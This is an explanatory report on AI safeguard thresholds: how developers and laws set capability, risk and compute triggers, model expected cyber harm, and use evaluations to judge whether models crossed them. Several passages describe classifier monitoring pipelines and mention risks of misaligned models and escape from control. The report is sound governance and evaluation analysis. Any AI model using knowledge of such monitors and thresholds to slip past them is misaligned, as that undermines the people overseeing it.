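# Capability and risk thresholds for AI safeguards: setting them, moving them, and what they signal

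## What safeguard thresholds are and how they work

A safeguard threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which an AI developer must apply a specified safeguard. The safeguard may be a filter on the model's answers, tighter security around the files that hold the model, a limit on who can use it, a halt to its development or a report to the police. Some thresholds concern a whole model. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of hacking ability, even while the model is still in development. Other thresholds concern a single user, such as how alarming a conversation must be before a company's staff report it to the authorities. Developers set thresholds in their policies and governments set them in law, and both can lower them so that safeguards apply earlier. Lowering a threshold may prevent more harm, or it may have little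 effect on harm and mainly change what the public hears.

To apply a threshold, someone measures something about a model or user, compares the result with the threshold, decides whether it has been reached, and applies the corresponding safeguard. OpenAI followed these steps in 2026 with a model named Astra. It tested the model's coding and hacking skill internally and used the threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. Under that policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools attached, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities, based on expert assessments as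 well as test results. By September 1 it had run more evaluations, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A developer practises precautionary activation if it applies safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI could not in August.

People inside the company make the decision using their own judgement. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, top management approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more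 subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Lowering a threshold does not fix tests that miss an ability or a safeguard that is too weak for it.

### Compute, capability, risk and outcome

Thresholds differ in what the developer measures. The usual classification is the one in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

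A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). This number is easy to check, and a developer can know it before training starts. But it is a rough proxy, because better algorithms get more ability out of less calculation. A compute threshold therefore misses small dangerous models and includes large harmless ones. The Forum recommends it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

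According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade-press report from December, OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on shared capability limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes one. The limits would rest partly on another general measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their scores and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step.

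A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. The Forum's example is a system that gives clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and testers can measure it today, but testing ability alone doesn't account for who will use the model and under what restrictions.

A risk threshold combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Aviation regulators use one when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Risk thresholds are tied more directly to what people care about than any other kind of threshold, but they are also the hardest to apply to AI. AI developers lack the long accident records and well-understood failure modes that aviation has, so their probability estimates are uncertain.

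An outcome threshold starts from an event that nobody should tolerate and the scenarios that lead to it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by a group that tests AI models, reproduces Meta's version. One of Meta's outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario that leads to this outcome, small cells of such people consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta then asks whether its model would uniquely enable the scenario. The approach suits knowledge with both good and bad uses because it tests whether a particular attack becomes possible, so a model does not fail merely for knowing biology.

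Most developers use capability thresholds, which they derive by working back from a harm they consider unacceptable. The Forum calls this a compromise, because capabilities track risk more closely than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. The drawback is that a developer can show that a model has crossed a threshold without showing how much harm that adds.

### Whole models and single cases

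Developers use model-level thresholds to decide whether a whole model needs safeguards, and case-level thresholds to decide whether to block, ban or report a single request, conversation or account. Crossing a model-level threshold often leads to a very large number of case-level decisions. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for the protections it would add once a model crossed the capability level relevant to dangerous weapons work. Small programs called classifiers would read each prompt and answer, updating a score as the answer was generated so that the system could step in partway through. A cheap model would scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model, and human reviewers would take the cases that needed judgement. Each of these handovers needs its own case-level threshold.

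Lowering a threshold of either kind means catching more, because safeguards start at less capability, less risk or weaker evidence. A speed camera set to 60, for example, photographs more cars than one set to 70. This is the opposite of "lowering standards", which means catching less. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a recent example. The company already had a "critical capability level" for models that help people with low to medium resources towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with extra expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked capability level" for help to the same people that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. The safeguard at this level is lighter. A model that reaches only the tracked level gets a review of the risk left over after its protections, but does not need the safety case, a fuller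 written argument that the risk is acceptable, which Google DeepMind requires at the critical level.

### Errors and base rates

Any threshold produces some errors, as a metal detector at a museum door illustrates. Suppose that 10,000 people visit in a week and ten of them carry a knife. The detector sounds for nine of the ten, which are true positives, and misses the tenth, which is a false negative. It also sounds for 2 per cent of the harmless visitors because of keys and belt buckles, giving about 200 false positives. Nine of the roughly 209 alarms, or about 4 per cent, are therefore real.

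Now the museum lowers the threshold by making the detector more sensitive. It detects all ten knives but also sounds for 5 per cent of everyone else. The guards find one more knife and search about 300 more innocent people, and the share of alarms caused by a knife drops to 2 per cent. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a knife in the galleries might do and how burdensome the searches are.

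The same machine would look far better at a door where one visitor in ten was armed. At its original setting it would catch 900 of 1,000 knives and trouble 180 harmless people, so 83 per cent of its alarms would be real. Only the base rate has changed, meaning the share of all cases that are truly dangerous before any test. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of dangerous cases that the test catches and *f* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, then

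share of alarms that are real = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. *b* is usually tiny for case-level thresholds, since a popular chatbot handles enormous numbers of conversations and nearly all of them are harmless. But a developer builds few models, tests each at length and expects each new flagship to be stronger than the last, so the chance that the next one exceeds a model-level threshold may be substantial.

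### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI's current published framework is version 2, from April 2025, and the company judged Astra against it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. This wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind's is at version 3.1, from April 17. Anthropic's policy refers to "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons, labeled CB-1 and CB-2 for short.

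| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats; or automates cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws; or does as much for research as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Stronger security in all three areas; for weapons and cyber, safeguards against misuse before release; for cyber, also safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
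| OpenAI: Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel biological threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people; or builds zero-day exploits across many hardened critical systems, or plans and runs novel attacks from a broad goal; or fully automates AI research | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
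| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls, a search for ways round them, and security measures, at least as strong as today's |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Stands in for world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a novel weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | The same protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
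| Anthropic: AI R&D | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, risk reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind: critical levels for misuse | Adds to expected harm at severe scale through help with weapons, high-impact cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | An approved safety case before general release; security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups |
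| Google DeepMind: critical levels for AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | An approved safety case before general release or high-risk internal use; still tighter security |

The commitments in the right-hand column differ in how firm they are. OpenAI's Critical row requires OpenAI to stop. Anthropic's rows describe what it plans to do as a company. It also publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but declines to follow them unconditionally on its own. For example, at the AI R&D threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches the level to decide on specific measures, and it may count a rival's similar, less protected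 model as a reason to accept more risk.

The three companies also use different baselines for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. OpenAI compares its High biological level with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed date in the past keeps the threshold from rising as each new model makes the uplift from the next one look smaller.

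The companies disagree on how much acceleration of AI research is too much. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a doubled year. A lasting threefold speed-up due to AI would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet this OpenAI test.

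Since the summer, OpenAI has added further checks alongside its two levels, High and Critical. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. These reviews apply at each stage of a model's lifecycle, whereas the levels depend on what the model can do.

### From company policies to law

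METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first on September 19 of that year, and OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on December 18. Google DeepMind published its first version on May 17, 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such protocols, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published policies. All twelve included some protections for released models, but only nine used capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not), and eight set conditions for halting development. They most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Several companies have since rewritten their policies, Anthropic most thoroughly.

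*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company documents as a foundation for later legislation, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. It is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of such models must assess and reduce that risk. Those that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also promise, in a clause that METR reproduces, to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier above what the model has reached.

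California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a serious crim​e that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. New York's legislature first set the level of harm in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the act close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

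California's statute thus defines how large a catastrophe must be and lets each developer choose the capability level at which safeguards begin. The companies' own definitions of the worst harm set a much higher bar. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, although it says its wider protections also cover smaller harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats and addresses the statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) did the same in May with a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its duties in California and Europe. A model could in principle pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition while staying below every level in its developer's main policy.

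## Working back from unacceptable harm to a threshold

To justify a capability threshold, a developer has to connect an ability with a harm. It needs grounds for thinking that a model below the threshold is safe enough without the extra safeguard and that a model above it is not. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that developers first set a risk threshold, then use it to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold, which is easier to test, when deciding whether to train or release a model.

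Suppose the risk threshold limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. The developer then builds a risk model, a map of the routes by which the system's abilities could lead to that damage. The routes also depend on factors outside the AI, such as how many criminals want to try, whether they can get access and how well their targets defend themselves. The developer looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit, and writes that level into its policy. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits similarly to judge which new requirements to place on power plants.

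AI companies were doing part of this by 2024. But Koessler and colleagues found that the companies mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. A threshold based only on possibility can be too strict, since the people who would misuse the model may never get access to it, or society may improve its defences first.

### Why start from risk

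A company that starts from a risk threshold is less likely to put effort into guarding against a harmless ability. Starting from risk also lets a company compare different dangers in a common unit. Without one, it may set its biological threshold at a much higher level of risk than its cyber threshold without noticing. Setting the limit before estimating the risk makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever estimate it gets is acceptable. A regulator that sets only the limit leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

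The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. Accident records are scarce, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easier. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having each one estimate only one stage of an attack.

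They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, yet leave the threshold unchanged because the capability is very useful or the estimate looks unreliable. That is reasonable while the estimates are so poor, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that a limit fixed in advance was meant to remove.

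A risk threshold also has to specify which harm counts. Counting harm over only twelve months would leave out a weapon that takes several years to build, though it would suit a company's yearly planning. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase, and in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. The baseline for measuring the increase is less clear. If each company may include its rivals' expected models in the baseline, each can use the others to excuse its own recklessness.

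### Estimating expected harm

To get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, someone has to estimate how much harm a given ability would add. The usual measure is expected harm:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts, 10 per cent succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 12 per cent, the expected harm rises to $144 million, so AI has added $44 million. An analyst repeats this calculation for every kind of attack and adds up the differences.

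Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into six steps:

1. Define the scenarios: who attacks, what they attack and by what means.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario, with the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage of the attack and the damage from a completed one.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.
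4. Choose key risk indicators, which are pieces of evidence about a model's ability, such as its score on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each factor in the risk model.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range that the experts consider plausible, and the results form a spread of possible totals.

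The fifth step is the hardest because the experts have to use a benchmark score to estimate the effect on real crime. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Nine cybersecurity experts then took part in a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert estimates over several rounds, but it covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. To produce more estimates, the researchers experimented with using language models in place of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

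*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper from September, counts both works among the few publications the field now relies on. This is a thin basis, because only one scenario has uplift estimates from a panel of human experts.

### A calculation for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that all companies would share. As part of the proposal, it applies the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm a model with this ability would add in a year if anyone could use it through the developer's servers.

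The calculation starts from a baseline of about $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage without AI. The figure comes from an earlier study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who compared 27 previous estimates and combined victim surveys with data on security spending. Their 90 per cent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI are far smaller, at $16.6 billion in 2024, but many victims never report their losses.

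Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from ordinary phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. For each kind they assume a number of extra attempts due to AI and a success rate for those attempts. Phishing has a baseline of 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed at an average cost of $10,000, or $80 billion in all. They assume that AI adds a fifth more attempts and that 12 per cent of the new ones succeed:

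16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

The estimate for ransomware against large companies assumes 5,000 extra attempts and $4 million in harm per success. In this case the success rate, 60 per cent, comes directly from the network test, so the added harm is $12 billion. The ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion in harm a year.

That total assumes public access. The estimated harm under other release conditions is the total multiplied by an exposure factor, which is the danger that remains under those conditions as a fraction of the danger under public access. The factor varies with the kind of attacker.

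| Who can use the model | Exposure (public access = 1) | Added harm per year | Range for baselines of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a copy to download | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
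| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

In this calculation the same model does more than 400 times as much harm when anyone can download it as when only vetted customers can use it. Someone with a copy can retrain it, strip out its protections and build it into automated attack tools. Vetting keeps out most petty criminals, who would fail an identity check, but it works less well against a state whose agents can pose as an ordinary business. The threshold should therefore include release conditions, because one based only on ability would apply equally to a model on the open internet and one in a locked laboratory.

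The calculation also works in reverse. If society will tolerate $1 billion in added harm a year, safeguards must cut exposure to

$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 1.5 per cent

of what it would be under public access. For a limit of $500 million the figure is about 0.7 per cent. A developer that restricts its model to trusted customers would then have to show that it meets the target, with evidence on how often impostors pass its identity checks, how often users get round its filters, how much misuse its monitoring misses and how well it protects the model from theft. Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any existing scheme does so.

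### How far the cyber result holds

Almost all the inputs are the authors' guesses, which they call priors. Only the $500 billion total has a firm outside source, and the authors chose the ten baseline rows to add up to it. The exposure factors have no source. The authors also left out the Monte Carlo step, so the $67.9 billion figure is a point estimate with no uncertainty range.

One of the guesses, a 60 per cent success rate for an attack on a large company, is taken from the network test and conflicts with other evidence. A criminal has to get through every stage of an attack, so we can also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of passing each stage. Stage-by-stage figures from Barrett and colleagues give 8.4 per cent, about a seventh of that guess. Anterola and colleagues report the gap but do not resolve it. Neither number deserves much confidence, because the stage-by-stage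 figures come from a different sort of attack and the test used a simulated network rather than a real company with defenders on duty.

Another choice, applying the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, makes the total too low. If existing phishers' success rate also rose from 10 to 12 per cent, the phishing row would increase from $19.2 billion to $35.2 billion.

The total also barely depends on whether a model can complete the simulated network attack, which was the ability that was supposed to matter. For a model that never completes it, the same method gives about $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. A developer can't use these figures to find the level of ability at which risk becomes unacceptable, since much weaker models are also far over the $1 billion line. Anterola and colleagues instead base the threshold on the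 network test and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

#### Defensive uses

The calculation sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, although a model that can find a security flaw can also help to fix it. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks, where Anterola and colleagues believe that defensive AI is most mature. They test the assumption by letting defenders cancel part of that harm:

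| Share of low-skill harm cancelled | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25 per cent | $55.5 billion |
| 50 per cent | $43.1 billion |
| 75 per cent | $30.7 billion |

Even if defenders cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain from more skilled attacks. But the test counts defenders' work only when it cancels harm that AI has added. Defenders might also use AI to reduce existing crime, and cutting the $500 billion baseline by about 14 per cent would outweigh the whole $67.9 billion. The calculation therefore estimates gross harm and cannot show whether releasing the model would leave the world worse off.

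#### A yearly total and a single incident

The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total over millions of incidents, and acknowledge that the figure is only a reference for scale. This makes a large difference, because only two of their ten kinds of attack, disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising a country's systems, cost more than $1 billion per success on average. On their inputs, AI would add one such success roughly every 400 years. It would also add a successful attack through a software supplier about every three years, at an average cost of $500 million, and some of these could pass $1 billion.

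A yearly limit of $1 billion is also very strict, because it is only 0.2 per cent of the baseline. Any tool that made criminals slightly more productive could exceed it.

Most of these problems don't change the conclusion that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would probably add more than $1 billion a year in gross harm. The total is still $13.6 billion with the lowest baseline, and about $3.7 billion if defenders also cancelled all the low-skill harm. It falls below $1 billion, to roughly $0.6 billion, only if we also assume that the success rate for attacks on large companies is 8.4 per cent. The finding that vetted access is safe enough is much weaker because, although it holds for every baseline in the table, it depends entirely on exposure factors that nobody has measured.

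### Why biology yields no number

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues decline to put numbers into it. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can check and correct their estimates against police complaints or records of breaches. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people an attack would harm. Experts can offer judgements about attacks that have never happened, but no data exist to check them.

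Biology has no test equivalent to the simulated network for hacking. The existing tests mostly measure knowledge, and models already score near the maximum on some of them. Practical work is harder to test and is more likely to stop an attacker. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the knowledge stages and a 1 per cent chance of getting through the practical ones, its overall chance of success is 0.9 per cent. Perfect knowledge would raise that only to 1 per cent. Anterola and colleagues caution that this protection may not last, because laboratory automation and specialised design software are starting to lower the practical barriers too.

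They say a numerical threshold would require experts to estimate how much a model helps at each stage. The threshold would apply if the model multiplied the overall chance of success by a factor chosen in advance, such as two, and the gain would have to come from the stages that now stop attackers. Those estimates don't exist yet, so companies still judge by less direct evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

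### A speed limit for AI research

Automated AI research involves no particular attack to model. The worry is that faster progress would leave less time to prepare for every other danger, including the loss of control over AI systems. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their threshold on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A model would cross the threshold if it caused AI to advance at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

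They derive this from the companies' own policies. If the pace of progress doubles, as in Anthropic's policy, a year brings one extra year of progress. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, each month brings four extra months of progress, so three months bring the same extra year. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either.

To measure the speed, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks:

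rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between releases.

They compare this rate with a trend from a fixed period in the past, so that steady acceleration doesn't keep raising the standard. For Anthropic's models, the formula gives a rise of 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well below the fivefold threshold.

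This threshold is easier to check than the other two, but it is lax. A lasting 2.7-fold speed-up would never trigger it or OpenAI's test, even though that exceeds the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires. Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose the less demanding rule as a minimum that every company has in effect already accepted.

The measure also lags behind events, because the developer had to build the new model before it could help with research. The index doesn't show what caused a jump, either. A company might simply have used more computing power, although Anterola and colleagues argue that such rapid progress would justify extra safeguards anyway. Their trend for Anthropic rests on just two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a different starting point could change the result.

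### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of these methods can determine how much harm to accept. Anterola and colleagues took their $1 billion limit from a statute. If the limit were half as high, a developer would have to cut exposure twice as far.

Koessler and colleagues looked at how regulators in other industries choose risk limits. Some study the risks that people already accept in daily life, such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied a limit from another industry or country. Their limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are also disproportionately strict about large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

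Many industries use two limits instead of one. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

Koessler and colleagues think that AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. That will be difficult because the value of a scientific discovery made with AI may never show up in a company's revenue, whereas maritime regulators could use airline revenues to work out how much benefit justifies a given risk of death.

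They prefer that regulators decide. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI disaster are outside the company that caused it, so a regulator has more legitimacy and better incentives than the company. Until regulators act, companies should at least define their own limits.

A survey of experts supports parts of this approach. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Oxford, GovAI and the OECD invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts. The survey asked the 166 who took part to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

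| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
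| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents agreed with Koessler and colleagues that risk thresholds should inform decisions, and on average were neutral about making them a strict rule. They were less supportive of using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. People in private companies were roughly neutral on this, at −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. The respondents wanted broad panels to decide, and rejected leaving the decision to governments alone or companies alone.

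Respondents were most divided on whether any thresholds should be defined by training compute. They also disagreed considerably about whether companies should use capability thresholds to decide when to pause development, and whether models that anyone can download should have separate thresholds. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, a notable lack of conviction about the sort of calculation that Anterola and colleagues attempt.

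The survey is weaker evidence for the procedure than its size suggests. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both, and the questionnaire used many of the same concepts as the procedure. It had no question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues concede that this may have implied that they are. Some respondents questioned the suitability of thresholds in the open comments. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, and fewer than 120 answered the later questions.

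## Testing whether a model has crossed, and how much margin to leave

Showing that a model has crossed a threshold takes much less evidence than showing that it hasn't. A few good examples of the model doing what the threshold describes may be enough to show that it has crossed. To rule this out, a developer has to show that the model can't do it with any instructions or tools, even with as much computing power as an attacker might pay for. Failed attempts are weak evidence of that, because the next attempt might succeed.

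### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model tries a simulated attack ten times and succeeds twice. The observed success rate is 20 per cent, but the true rate, which testers would see if they could repeat the attack indefinitely, could be quite different. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100. The Clopper–Pearson method, which suits small numbers of trials, sets the lower end at the rate for which two or more successes would happen 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end at the rate for which two or fewer would. For two successes in ten, the interval runs from about 3 per cent to 56 per cent.

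Ten failures in ten attempts are less conclusive than they look. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which doesn't fall to 2.5 per cent until *p* reaches 0.31. To rule out a success rate of *p* with 95 per cent confidence, testers need *n* straight failures, where

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Ruling out a success rate of 5 per cent or higher takes 59 failures with no successes, because 0.95^58 is still slightly above 0.05. This test is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5 per cent chance of error at the upper end. By the same standard, ten failures rule out only rates above 26 per cent.

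| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Straight failures needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 3 per cent | 9 |
| 20 per cent | 11 per cent | 14 |
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 299 |

A low success rate can still matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 5 per cent, 14 attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. The figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the testers have set up the model's tools badly, all 59 attempts may fail for the same reason, and the model's real ability remains unknown.

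Long tests are expensive to repeat, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool, optstop, to reduce the repetition. According to AISI, it keeps running trials where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

### The simulated network attack

AISI also built the 32-step attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues used in their cybercrime estimate. AISI calls it "The Last Ones" and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it, then take it over completely. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

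Published scores on this test differ, partly because AISI tested more than one checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint. The Decoder identified the newer checkpoint as the version Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from a much stronger later one.

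The scores for GPT-5.5 are harder to reconcile. OpenAI reported in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release, that AISI's pre-release test produced 1 completion in 10. Anterola and colleagues cite that card but give 2 in 10, and AISI's May post gives 3 in 10.

| Model and source of the count | Full completions | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
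| GPT-5.5, system card | 1 of 10 | 0.003 to 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5, as Anterola and colleagues give it | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's May post | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
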